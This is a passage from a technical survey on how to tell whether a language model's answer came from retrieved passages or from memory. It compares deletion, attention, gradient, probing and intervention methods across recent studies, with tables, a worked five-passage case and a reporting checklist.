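Results in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* suggest that this damage can be large. The paper's comprehensiveness score divides the change in the model's output by the change from setting the whole input to zero. If removal only took away information, the score should rarely exceed 1, because partial removal leaves more information than complete removal. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, every method, including the random baseline, averaged above 1.5 with one of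 the two smaller models tested, so partial removal apparently disrupted that model's output more than complete removal did.

Removing whole passages should cause less damage, and researchers can check this by removing random passages of the same length. If removing random passages lowers the answer's probability almost as much as removing the top-ranked ones, the drop is weak evidence for the ranking.

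### Comparing methods after removing equal amounts

Many deletion tests use the scores themselves to decide how much to remove, so methods with concentrated scores and methods with diffuse scores face different tests. The January 2026 paper examined a pair of measures, Soft-NS and Soft-NC, that have this problem. Soft-NS, a version of sufficiency, keeps each token's embedding with a probability equal to the token's score and otherwise sets it to zero. Let D(kept) be the distance between the model's original next-token probabilities and those for the altered input, and D(blank) the distance when the whole input is zero. Then

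Soft-NS = [D(blank) − D(kept)] / D(blank), or zero if this is negative.

If D(blank) is 0.8 and D(kept) is 0.2, the result is 0.75. Soft-NC, a version of comprehensiveness, removes each token with a probability equal to its score and computes D(removed)/D(blank).

A method that gives every token a high score keeps most of the input, so it does well on Soft-NS whether or not it found the important tokens. The paper showed this on film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B.

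| Method | Average number of words kept | Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Last-layer attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |

Random scores beat every method except Grad-ELLM, the paper's own combination of gradients and attention, because they kept the most words.

The proposed correction raises each of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that their average equals a target π. For instance, scores of 0.81, 0.25, 0.16 and 0.04 average 0.315. With α = 0.5, they become 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, which average 0.5. The order of the tokens stays the same, but every method now keeps or removes the same number of tokens on average. The test is repeated for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95, and the reported result is the area under the resulting curve.

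The table gives the corrected results for Llama-3.1-70B, averaged over five datasets. Higher is better in both columns.

| Method | Corrected sufficiency | Corrected comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 0.619 | 0.416 |
| Plain gradient | 0.603 | 0.385 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.601 | 0.366 |
| Input times gradient | 0.595 | 0.372 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.593 | 0.378 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.593 | 0.420 |
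| Random scores | 0.510 | 0.377 |

The correction worked for sufficiency, where random scores now come last. It didn't separate the methods well on comprehensiveness, where random scores beat integrated gradients and input times gradient and nearly tied with Value Zeroing. On BoolQ, the dataset most like question answering from passages, random scores beat every method except Grad-ELLM. One likely reason is that any change in the output raises the comprehensiveness score, so erasing tokens all over the text can score well by making it unreadable.

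The results for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B were similarly mixed. Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness for both, but no method dominated on sufficiency. In the paper's example curves, most methods beat random scores only when π was above about 0.5. The perturbation method led on Llama-3.1-8B under ordinary deletion but not in the corrected results for the larger model, although the two tests also used different datasets.

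All these scores are for tokens, but the same problem can affect passages. A method that adds up token scores tends to favour long passages, so removing its top five may delete twice as much text as removing another method's top five. Researchers could instead remove passages in order of rank until they have deleted the same number of words for each method and for a random ranking.

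## When the model may have answered from memory

As the Lincoln example showed, removing a passage that states the answer may have almost no effect if the model can answer from memory. Removing the two passages that give the birthday lowers the log-probability of 1809 by only 0.04 for Lincoln, compared with 3.85 for the invented Abel Corwin.

Memory limits how high these scores can be. If the answer still has probability v after a removal, the drop in log-probability can't exceed −log v. In the Lincoln example, v is 0.93, so the drop can't exceed about 0.07, even if the model copied the date from the passage. Shapley values have the same problem. The five values for Lincoln must add up to 0.97 − 0.95 = 0.02, so the cabin passage will probably score about as low as the one about sourdough.

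A near-zero removal score can therefore mean that the passage is irrelevant, that another passage repeats it, or that the model can produce the answer from memory. Removing a passage mostly tests whether the model can answer without it, rather than whether the model used it when it was present.

### High attention without an effect

Attention can also give a high score to text that didn't supply the answer. In their 2025 study, Basu and colleagues proposed using a single well-chosen head for attribution and also examined models answering from memory. They looked for circuits, the sets of components whose replacement makes the model lose its answer.

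Answering from memory involved more than 30 attention heads, compared with about ten for answering from the context. It also relied more on the feed-forward layers, which process each token position separately. The circuits for the two ways of answering shared few of their most important components. Yet when the model answered from memory, the head chosen for attribution still put high weight on the place in the context where the answer belonged.

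To make the models rely on memory, the researchers had replaced the answer in the context with an unrelated token, which is a dash in the published examples. For example, a passage about an Antarctic mountain read "Located in —", so the head was attending to a token that didn't contain the answer. This is good evidence that high attention doesn't identify the source of an answer, but weaker evidence about the more common case, in which a passage states the same fact that the model has memorized.

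### Putting the facts into the model's weights

In July 2026, Trinh and colleagues tested four attribution methods by changing what the models could answer from memory. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on a collection of cybersecurity texts, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions asked without any passages rose from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3-8B.

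Their dataset, WMDP-Cyber++, has 1,987 questions with six passages each. Three passages come from the fine-tuning texts and are labeled "in-weight". The other three come from a collection the models never saw during fine-tuning and are labeled "in-context". For each group, a search found ten candidates, GPT-4o rated their relevance from 0 to 10, and the researchers kept the best three.

These labels record whether the model trained on a passage, not whether it used it. They may also be wrong about what the model knew, because an unseen passage can repeat a fact from the fine-tuning texts or one the model knew before fine-tuning.

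The researchers scored the passages with the original model and again with the fine-tuned one, then compared the rankings by rank-biased overlap with p = 0.5. The overlap ranged from 0.34 to 0.56, depending on the method and model. That is low, since two random orders of six passages would average about 0.33.

A model that has learned a fact may really depend less on the passage that states it, so even a faithful ranking of the passages could change. Trinh and colleagues conclude that a method's scores depend on what the model already knows and count this against the methods, but it isn't necessarily a flaw. The two models may also have given different answers to many questions, and different passages may have shaped the right and wrong answers. Comparison with a third model, fine-tuned on unrelated text, would show how much of the change comes from the new knowledge.

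The researchers then tried to tell the two kinds of passage apart by their scores. They kept only the questions that the fine-tuned model answered correctly without passages but the original model didn't. For two of the methods, they labelled a passage in-context if it received at least one-sixth of the total positive score, and in-weight otherwise. For the other two, the rule also depended on how well the model could produce the answer without passages. The best accuracy was 0.52, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

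The one-sixth rule makes high accuracy difficult. If one unseen passage receives nearly the whole score, the rule labels that passage and the three fine-tuning passages correctly but mislabels the other two unseen passages, for an accuracy of 0.67. But the scores also performed near chance when the researchers varied the threshold, so the rule isn't the main problem. A more likely cause is that unhelpful passages and memorised ones both score near zero.

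### Deletion scores and task-based scores

Trinh and colleagues also compared the methods using ordinary deletion measures. The table shows those results, from TyDi QA, beside the task-based results from WMDP-Cyber++. The task score is the geometric mean of their sufficiency and necessity measures described earlier, for the top passage alone. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the task score and the ranking overlap.

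| Model and method | Top-1 drop | Linear datamodeling score | Task score | Ranking overlap | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3 8B** | | | | | |
| ContextCite | 64.2 | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AttriBoT | 38.9 | 0.88 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| TracLLM | 17.3 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| TokenShapley | 11.2 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| **Qwen3-8B** | | | | | |
| ContextCite | 61.7 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
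| AttriBoT | 99.8 | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| TracLLM | 50.2 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| TokenShapley | 49.8 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| **Qwen3-32B** | | | | | |
| ContextCite | 40.9 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| AttriBoT | 41.1 | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| TracLLM | 19.6 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| TokenShapley | 6.5 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.25 |

TracLLM came third on the top-1 drop for every model but first on the task score. TokenShapley, which compares the hidden states of answer tokens and passage tokens, did worst on both. The different datasets could explain part of the contrast. The Llama task scores also look imprecise. For three of the four methods, every underlying share is a multiple of one-eighth, which suggests that the passages improved Llama's accuracy by very little, perhaps by a net eight questions.

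A bigger flaw in the combined score is that it favors methods that don't use the model. Ranking passages by the words they share with the question would give the same order before and after fine-tuning, so its overlap would be 1. Even with a task score of only 0.30, its combined score would be 0.46, higher than any in the table.

### Why AttriBoT trails ContextCite on Llama

AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out. No method can score higher on the top-1 drop than exact leave-one-out, but on Llama, AttriBoT scored well below ContextCite on TyDi QA and also trailed it on HotpotQA (23.3 versus 41.7).

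AttriBoT's shortcuts could explain some of the gap. When Liu and colleagues used Llama 8B to choose ten passages for Llama 70B to score, they missed 15% of the passages that stood out in the large model's own scores. Trinh and colleagues don't say which shortcuts they used, and the formula they give for AttriBoT is for exact leave-one-out.

Their other figures suggest a different cause. On TyDi QA, removing the top five passages produces nearly the same drop for AttriBoT and TracLLM, 51.6 and 51.8, as would be expected if both had found most of what supported the answer. But the drop for ContextCite is 126.6. On HotpotQA, the drops are 31.8 for AttriBoT, 32.6 for TracLLM and 86.8 for ContextCite. With Qwen3-8B, ContextCite has the smallest drop on TyDi QA, at 120.0, compared with 146.4 for AttriBoT and 147.3 for TracLLM.

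This pattern could arise if the researchers tested ContextCite on different answers than they used for the other methods, since the log-probability of a longer answer can fall further. If so, the top-1 drops for the two smaller models can't be compared across methods. Rerunning all four methods on one saved set of answers would show whether this explains the pattern.

### Changing a value and asking again

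Fine-tuning controls what a model has learned but doesn't show which information the model used for a particular answer. In November 2026, Abbas and colleagues addressed this with value substitution. They find a value, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replace it throughout the passages with a false one, and ask the question again. They label the claim contextual if the model now gives the false value, and parametric, meaning it came from memory, if the model repeats the original.

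The experiment used 800 questions from the ASQA dataset, with five passages per question. For each model, between 417 and 498 claims received a label.

| Model | Claims from memory | Before correcting for titles |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | – |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 18.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 22.3% |

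The last column comes from a mistake in the first version of the test, which edited the body of each passage but not its title. The body of a passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" might say 2029, so a model could read the true year in the title and have its answer labelled "parametric". Human annotators who couldn't see the automatic labels disagreed with 18 of 97, and this leak caused 15 of those disagreements. Across the test conditions, 31% to 95% of the claims first labelled parametric still had the true value visible in a title or in the question. Overall, the leak had roughly doubled the measured rates.

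Even the corrected rates depend on how far the false value is from the true one and on how many worked examples the prompt contains. By default, the software moved a year by 18 to 40 years, and the rate for Qwen2.5-7B was 8.2%. The rate fell to 4.6% when the software moved the year by only 2 to 5 years and rose to 16.3% when it moved the year by 120 to 200. The rate was 5.4% with no worked examples in the prompt and 12.6% with four.

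Abbas and colleagues accept that they are partly measuring resistance to implausible claims. In one case, given passages with an edited date, Qwen2.5-7B wrote that Apple released the first iPhone in 1967. Rejecting this date would be reasonable, but it wouldn't prove that a model had ignored the passages when they gave the right year. The model might copy from a source that looks correct and answer from memory when the source looks wrong. A model could also answer the original prompt from memory and still follow the edited passages.

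### Ten methods on the same claims

Abbas and colleagues then tested whether ten methods could separate the parametric claims from the contextual ones without editing anything. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen parametric claim as more like memory than a randomly chosen contextual one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows averages over the six models.

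| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon divergence at the disputed token, with and without passages | 0.789 |
| Change in uncertainty at the disputed token, with and without passages | 0.788 |
| ConSens, a similar contrast over more of the text | 0.699 |
| Sufficiency of a passage | 0.674 |
| Change in the sentence's likelihood, with and without passages | 0.669 |
| Leave-one-out, summed over passages | 0.615 |
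| Leave-one-out, largest score | 0.613 |
| Necessity of a passage | 0.594 |
| Automated check of whether a passage supports the claim | 0.514 |
| TrustMargin, a comparison of likelihood margins | 0.462 |

The two best methods compare the model's predictions for only the disputed value, such as the year, with all the passages present and with none. If the model is nearly as sure of the year without the passages, the claim seems to have come from memory. Averaging over a whole sentence weakens this signal by including words that don't depend on the fact.

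Leave-one-out did worse partly because another passage or the model's memory can often supply the same value. On Qwen2.5-7B, ContextCite had an AUROC of 0.507, compared with 0.541 for leave-one-out. However, these methods rank passages against each other, which is not what the test measured.

The best signals mostly measure what the model already knows. For five of the six models, confidence in the disputed value separated the two groups no better than chance when the passages were present. Confidence measured without the passages had an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.81.

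A model that can produce a value without any passages may still follow the passages when it has them. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the value without passages for 220 claims, but it followed the edited passages on 191 of them. The other 29 (13.2%) counted as parametric, meaning answered from memory, compared with 2.9% of the 205 claims where it couldn't produce the value. Restricting the analysis to claims the model already knew lowered the AUROC from 0.776 to 0.651.

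A practical detector would also have to find the disputed value by itself. Scoring every number in the answer and using the most suspicious one lowered the AUROC on Qwen2.5-7B from 0.760 to 0.668. Because answers from memory were rare, only 45% of flags were correct even in the most reliable set.

Abbas and colleagues didn't run any method that uses attention weights or hidden states (the lists of numbers a model computes for each token). They acknowledge that such methods could pick up information that the output probabilities lack.

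### Evidence from hidden states

In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads hidden states, on examples where the answer could come from only one source, the passage or the model's memory. They removed the answer from the passage for facts the model knew, so the model had to answer from memory, and left it in for facts the model didn't know. The probe distinguished the two cases with a macro-F1 of up to 0.96, a measure of accuracy that gives both classes equal weight. On prompts where the passage contradicted the model's memory, it scored 0.77 to 0.81.

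When both sources could supply the answer, the probe labelled 87.1% of answers contextual. Qwen2.5-7B followed the edited passages on a similar share of known claims, 87% (191 of 220). The match is encouraging, but nobody knows the correct labels when both sources agree. The probe might partly detect that the answer appears in the prompt. Its accuracy fell to 0.724 when Brink and colleagues used a paragraph that stated the answer in an unrelated context.

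Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, compared hidden states with and without a document in the prompt. Across nine models, the difference helped separate documents that the model had probably seen in training from newer ones, with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.95. They stress that a model that has seen a document can answer from memory but doesn't necessarily do so, so their method can't establish which source a given answer used.

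In a third study, *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) asked four models whether their answers came from the document or from their own knowledge. After each model answered, but before asking about the source, they edited its stored attention keys and values. Replacing or deleting those for the document never changed the model's reply about the source. Copying in those for the question and answer from another run, with the same words but a different document, always changed the reply to match that run.

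The reply therefore depends on a trace left while the model was answering, not on rereading the document. But the trace may reflect only that a supporting document was present. A model given the sentence "The capital of France is Paris" could say that its answer came from the document even if it had recalled the fact from memory. Afendulev and colleagues say that their experiments don't distinguish between using the document and recalling the fact.

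### Citations added after the fact

A model that answers from memory may still cite a passage. In tests by Abbas and colleagues, the four models above 1.5 billion parameters cited a passage for 89% to 100% of the claims they made from memory, about as often as for claims they took from the passages. When all the passages about *Smokey and the Bandit* were changed to date the film to 1952, Qwen2.5-7B still gave the correct year, 1977, and cited three of the changed passages.

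Wallat and colleagues call it post-rationalisation when a model answers from memory and then cites a passage that seems to support the answer. In December 2024 they reported that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful, based on tests of Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to write cited answers. They collected its answers to questions from Natural Questions, took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different document, and asked again. If the model cited the altered document, they counted this as a sign of post-rationalisation, because the phrase alone doesn't support the answer.

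The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was a random document, 57% when the model had earlier judged it relevant but hadn't cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. The test was designed to provoke bad citations, so the 57% isn't an estimate of how common they are in ordinary use. It also isn't evidence that the answers came from memory, because the model may have read the fact in the right document and then cited another one that contained the same words.

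van Dort and Heuss found a mechanism that could produce both kinds of error. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the same question with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one, then copied internal states between the two runs to see which of them made the model add a citation. One important state was at the entity's name in the question, such as "Uganda", and seemed to record whether the document had mentioned the same name. The state at the answer itself was not among the most decisive.

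Strengthening the components behind this process by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations and barely affected whether the answers were correct. The model can apparently cite a document because the names match, while a separate process produces the answer.

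## Deciding between conflicting rankings

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) documented conflicts between attribution rankings for older kinds of model, using six methods, four datasets and eight models. It also surveyed data scientists and found that they had no principled way to resolve these conflicts.

There are four main policies for resolving such a conflict, and a good procedure borrows from all of them.

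### Let interventions decide

Under this policy, the researcher changes the prompt or the model's internal states, observes what happens to the answer, and rejects any ranking that doesn't fit the result. The best argument for it is that people who ask where an answer came from usually want to know what caused it. An attention weight or a gradient doesn't show that changing a passage would change the answer.

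Interventions are limited because each one measures only the effect of the change it makes. Masking copies of a fact, for instance, can't show which copy the model used. An intervention can also disturb something other than the evidence. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes a problem it calls structural dominance. Removing the question disrupts any answer, so a perturbation method may attribute the answer mostly to the question even when a retrieved passage supplied the fact. Such rankings can be misleading even when they are very stable. Scoring only the passages, while keeping the question and instructions fixed, avoids this problem.

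### Trust the winner of a planted test

Planted tests are the only ones in which the researcher knows the right answer beforehand, so a method that does well on them deserves some trust. But the best method depends on the test and on how success is measured. *TracLLM* ran its search with single-passage, leave-one-out and Shapley scores in turn, while varying the number of planted instructions and whether each was split across two passages, and no score was consistently the best. Sarpong and Commey cite earlier work in which the method that ranked highest on one faithfulness measure often ranked lowest on another.

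A published result is therefore weak guidance unless the test resembles the disputed case. The researcher can build a closer test by replacing the real name and value in the disputed prompt with invented ones, while keeping every passage's length and position. For the Lincoln question, this is the Abel Corwin version. If attention ranks the son passage first there, even though the model clearly took the date from the other passages, its ranking for Lincoln deserves little weight. The test is better at ruling out methods than at identifying the best one, because a method that passes could still fail on the original question, where the model may have memorized Lincoln's birthday.

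### Combine the methods

*TracLLM* computes three perturbation scores for each passage, doubles the leave-one-out score, and takes the highest of the three. A passage therefore ranks high if any one of its scores is high. In the paper's tests, this method did about as well as the best single score or better. It suits someone investigating an attack, who would rather check a harmless passage than miss a planted one.

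However, taking the maximum also keeps every method's false positives. Suppose a researcher extends it to attention and gradients, and rescales the scores so that each method's top passage gets a score of 1. If removal ranks passage 1 first, attention ranks passage 3 first and gradients rank passage 5 first, all three passages tie for first place and the conflict remains. The combined score also doesn't show whether a passage ranked high because it was necessary or because it was sufficient.

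There are more careful ways to combine scores:

- *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) takes a weighted average and chooses the weights to make the result more robust and more faithful. The weights can only be as good as the measure of faithfulness, and a deletion measure would favour removal methods again.
- *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) averages rankings and penalises an input when the methods disagree about its sign. If three methods score an input v, v and −2v, a plain average is zero, which would make the input look irrelevant. The penalty lowers its rank without discarding it. For passages, a researcher can check the sign directly by removing the passage and seeing whether the answer's probability rises or falls.
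- *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) keeps only the comparisons on which every ranking agrees and leaves the rest undecided. The paper applied this to rankings from several models, but it would work for several methods too. If the methods disagree about first place, no passage comes out on top, which is at least an honest result.

### Accept that the methods answer different questions

*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) argues that methods disagree mainly because they measure different effects, not because some are better than others. Sarpong and Commey take a similar view and propose the principle that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that both make the same choices, such as what counts as the absence of an input and which altered inputs to test. Following this principle keeps people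 from trying to pick the better method when neither is better.

Disagreement between two methods can reveal something about the model even when the methods measure different things. Leave-one-out and single-passage scores test different sets of passages, but if a passage has a high single-passage gain and a leave-one-out score near zero, the model can get the answer from that passage and also from something else. Neither score shows this alone. Attributing every disagreement to a difference in what the methods measure can also excuse bad methods. A gradient norm that ranks passages by their length does measure something different, but its ranking doesn't help identify which passage shaped the answer.

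### A procedure for resolving a conflict

1. State the question and the exact output it concerns. "Would the model still have written 1809 without passage 3?" has an answer that a test can give, while "Which passage mattered most?" doesn't.
2. Rule out differences caused by passage length, passage position or the way the scores were computed.
3. Compare the rankings with the patterns in the table below, and list the explanations that remain.
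4. Run the intervention for which those explanations predict different results. Writing the predictions down beforehand makes it harder to explain away a surprise.
5. Report the result, including what it leaves open.

The right ranking can depend on what it will be used for. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* proposes a score called RISE, which measures only what a passage adds to the rest of the context. Two passages that repeat each other therefore both score low. This is useful for finding unique information, but it would be unfair to both sources if the scores were used to credit them.

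For the second step, Sarpong and Commey recommend checking that both methods scored the same output and the same units, comparing their baselines and how they define absence, and rerunning each with more samples to see how much of the gap is approximation error. A disagreement counts as substantive only if it remains after these checks. When the units are passages, the researcher should also combine token scores the same way for each method, then reorder the passages and score them again.

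Passage order can affect removal scores as well as attention and gradients. *PICASO* (2025) tested an order-independent way of combining passages on Mamba2-2.7B, which isn't a transformer. Leave-one-out identified the relevant passages more precisely with this method than when the passages were concatenated in the prompt.

A researcher who moves the passages should leave the question where it was, because moving it too may change the answer being explained. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) gave ten models a relevant passage and four distracting ones. Overlap with the correct answers was 15.14 points higher, on a 100-point scale, when the question came after the passages than when it came before them.

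| Pattern | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| High attention, no removal effect | Another passage or memory supplies the same fact, or the passage draws attention without affecting the answer | Edit the passage's value, then remove it together with every passage that states the fact |
| High gradient norm, no removal effect | Noise, or a passage that works against the answer | See whether removal raises the answer's probability |
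| High single-passage score, low leave-one-out | Redundant passages, or memory | Run the model with no passages, then remove the suspected copies together |
| Low single-passage score, high leave-one-out | The passage works only with another one | Supply it with each of the other high-scoring passages |
| Scores follow position | The method favours a position, or the model does | Reorder the passages and check both the scores and the answer |
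| Long passages rank first | Small token scores add up | Average the token scores, or divide the text into equal lengths |
| Low scores everywhere | Memory, or several copies of the fact | Run the model with no passages, then edit the value everywhere |

Copies can lower the rank of a responsible passage even when a method handles them fairly well. Yuan and colleagues ran ContextCite on long documents and checked how it ranked the block of text that benchmark annotators had marked as the source. The block's average rank was 2.7 when the fact appeared nowhere else and 13.0 when there was a copy, and its score fell to about a third. All the copies together scored about as much as a single source normally would. Adding up the scores of known copies before ranking is therefore an easy fix for methods that divide credit among copies, but not for leave-one-out.

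The researcher first has to find the copies of the fact. Yuan and colleagues had a model write the fact as one sentence, searched for text containing that sentence's key words or numbers, and asked the model whether each result established the fact by itself. This method found about 55% of the pages with copies. If the answer stays the same after the researcher removes every copy found, it may still depend on one that the search missed.

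*TracLLM* avoids the search by removing the highest-ranked passages and rescoring the rest until the answer changes. With ten planted instructions and five passages removed at a time, this took 2.11 rounds on average and cut the rate of planted answers from 79% to 1%. Some of the removed passages may not have contributed to the original answer. Putting each one back by itself shows which can restore that answer.

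### A case with five passages

Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.92 with five passages in the prompt. The researcher has these results:

| Passages supplied | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|
| All five | 0.92 |
| Any four | at least 0.90 |
| 2, 3 and 5 | 0.12 |
| 1 alone | 0.88 |
| 4 alone | 0.86 |

Attention ranks passage 3 first, and gradients rank passage 5 first. The answer changes when the researcher edits the value in passages 1 and 4, but not when the researcher edits it in passage 3.

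No passage is necessary by itself, because removing any one lowers the answer's probability by at most 0.02. Removing passages 1 and 4 together lowers it by 0.80, although their separate effects add up to at most 0.04, so the model can use either passage when the other is missing. The edit shows that the answer depends on the value they state. Removal alone couldn't show this, since the two passages might have mattered for another reason, such as indicating which source to trust.

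Passages 1 and 4 each appear to be sufficient, but a run with no passages is missing. The 0.12 comes from a prompt that still contains passages 2, 3 and 5, which could be lowering the probability of an answer the model would give without any passages. If the probability with no passages were 0.85, passages 1 and 4 would add almost nothing on their own, and their main effect would be to counteract the other three. If it were also 0.12, and the other passages had no effect in any combination, the Shapley values would be about 0.41 for passage 1 and 0.39 for passage 4.

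The results don't show whether the model copied its answer from passage 1 or passage 4. Editing only one of them would make them conflict and show which one the model then follows. But the model might follow passage 1 in a conflict simply because that passage comes first, even if it copied from passage 4 when the two agreed.

Passage 3 isn't necessary, its value isn't the source of the answer, and passages 2, 3 and 5 together aren't sufficient. The attention passage 3 receives may be due to punctuation, or the model may have used the passage to work out what kind of value the question wanted. It could have helped in that way without being necessary, though passage 1 alone already gives 0.88, which leaves little room for improvement.

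The evidence about passage 5 is thinner because nobody edited its value. It could have a high gradient score without influencing the answer. When the prompt contains two copies of the fact, a small change to either copy barely affects the answer, so both may have gradients near zero, and noise can push another passage to first place. Passage 5 also comes last, and in tests by Sun and colleagues, integrated gradients favoured the later of two long passages. If the researcher moves passage 5 to the front and the new last passage then ranks first, position probably explains the score. Passage 5 might also make the answer less likely, in which case removing it would raise the answer's probability above 0.92.

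No method singled out passage 2. Removing it has little effect when the other passages are present, but it might still affect the answer if they were absent.

Attention and gradients therefore both rank the wrong passage first when the question is which passages the value in the answer depended on. The attention heads may still have placed most of their weight on passage 3, and the gradient may still have been largest for passage 5.

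### How many runs this takes

With n passages, testing the full context, every single removal and every pair removal takes

1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 runs.

Running the model with the full context, with each passage removed and with each pair removed takes 16 runs for five passages, 56 (1 + 10 + 45) for ten, and 1,276 for fifty. Scoring each of the n passages alone and the empty context adds n + 1 runs, for a total of 67 with ten passages. The sketching method of Liaw and colleagues can reduce the computation needed for single removals on an open model, but it doesn't estimate the effects of removing pairs.

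A shorter plan is to run the model with the full context, with an empty context, with each passage alone, and with each passage removed in turn, then remove together all the passages that produced large gains on their own. This takes 23 runs for ten passages. In the five-passage case, it would have identified passages 1 and 4 in 13 runs.

The shorter plan can miss some combinations. In the earlier example about the mill's founder, the cabin and Darwin passages could each score low alone, because neither mentions the mill, and low on leave-one-out, because the other can replace it. Removing both would reveal their role. But if three passages state the same fact, removing any two leaves one in place. A researcher who suspects more than two copies should remove every passage that states the fact.

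### Testing inside the model

With an open model, a researcher can also intervene on the computation while leaving the text unchanged. Ok and Lee use both attribution scores and such interventions in their main experiments. They investigated why 21 models answered multiple-choice questions better when the supporting text came before the question and options (69.26% correct) than after them (54.54%).

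They first found little support for two explanations: that the models were unfamiliar with the second format, and that they forgot the options. A third explanation was that each token in these models can read only earlier tokens, so options that come before the text can't take it into account. Several results fitted this. Models that read in both directions showed little or no gap, and when the text came last, leaving it out barely changed accuracy. Input times gradient also gave the supporting text 79.7% of the total score when it came first but only 33.5% when it came last. Ok and Lee then tested this explanation with two interventions:

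- **Attention blocking.** With the text first, they stopped the option tokens from attending to it. Accuracy fell from 69.26% to 42.46%.
- **Activation patching.** With the text last, they replaced the options' hidden states in the middle and later layers with those from the run where the text came first. Accuracy rose from 54.54% to 60.49%.

They describe blocking as a test of necessity and patching as a test of sufficiency. The results support their explanation, but not fully. Patching closed only about 40% of the gap, so giving the options access to the text was only partly sufficient. Blocking lowered accuracy to 12 points below that of the prompt with the text last, where the options can't read the text either, so blocking probably did some damage beyond cutting off the text.

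Control interventions help measure such damage. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) blocks one kind of connection between tokens, often in four consecutive layers, and compares the result with blocking other kinds in the same layers. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) repeats its intervention on randomly chosen heads from the same layers. It also notes that blocking a connection shifts its attention weight to other tokens rather than just removing it.

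In the five-passage case, the researcher could block the answer's attention to passage 3 and compare the effect with blocking an equally long passage that isn't suspected of shaping the answer. If blocking passage 3 lowers the answer's probability no further, the model probably didn't need to read it directly while writing the answer. Information from passage 3 could still reach the answer through other tokens. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) explains that when the answer can't attend to the question, the tokens in between can still read the question and pass its content on. Stopping every later token from reading passage 3 would prevent this, but that is almost the same as removing the passage while keeping the other tokens in place.

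The researcher could run a second prompt in which passages 1 and 4 state a different value of the same length, then copy the hidden states of those passages into the original run, one layer at a time. If copying at an early layer puts the new value in the answer but copying at a later layer does not, the model has already carried the value to other positions by the later layer.

Neither intervention shows which copy the model used. Blocking passage 1 still lets the model use passage 4, and patching only passage 1 makes the two passages conflict.

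### What is possible with a closed model

A researcher can't read attention weights or compute gradients for a closed model. Abbas and colleagues add that closed frontier models don't expose the token probabilities their detector needs. The researcher can still remove, edit and reorder passages and collect new answers. They can use an open model's attention to choose which passages to test, but can confirm the effect only from the closed model's answers.

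Counting answers works well for large effects. If the researcher samples ten answers per prompt, a probability of 0.92 gives about nine matching answers and a probability of 0.12 gives about one. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between 0.92 and 0.90, at the usual 5% significance level, would require roughly 3,200 answers per prompt. If removing a passage changes the probability that little, a researcher with a small sample can report only that the removal had no large effect. Sampling ten answers for each of the 56 prompts in the ten-passage design would take 560 calls.

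The researcher should run the original prompt repeatedly too. When Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 Sol identical inputs twice, 3% of its answers to their control questions changed between correct and incorrect. The researcher should also ask the question with no passages. *TracLLM* suggests this to check whether the model is answering from memory. On a closed model, the share of runs that give the same answer can replace the answer's probability.

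Ok and Lee tested their explanation on a closed Gemini model, using only its text output. Accuracy was 11.84 points higher when the supporting text came first, and the gap shrank to 1.97 points when the model reasoned step by step. They had expected the gap to shrink because reasoning written after the prompt can draw on both the text and the options. The result fits their explanation, but they couldn't check it by blocking or patching.

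### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for attribution studies:

1. the model and the exact output scored
2. what counts as one input, and any later changes to the scores, such as taking absolute values
3. the baseline
4. how the method represents a missing input
5. the path or sampling plan
6. the mathematical properties that the method satisfies
7. the number of samples, the random seeds and the remaining uncertainty
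8. the result of a sanity check
9. at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability
10. the known problems that apply to the case

One sanity check is to replace the model's weights with random numbers and rank the passages again. If the ranking stays the same, it probably reflects something like length or position rather than anything the model learned. Measures of a ranking's stability should accompany measures of its faithfulness, not replace them, since Trinh and colleagues found that consistent rankings aren't necessarily faithful.

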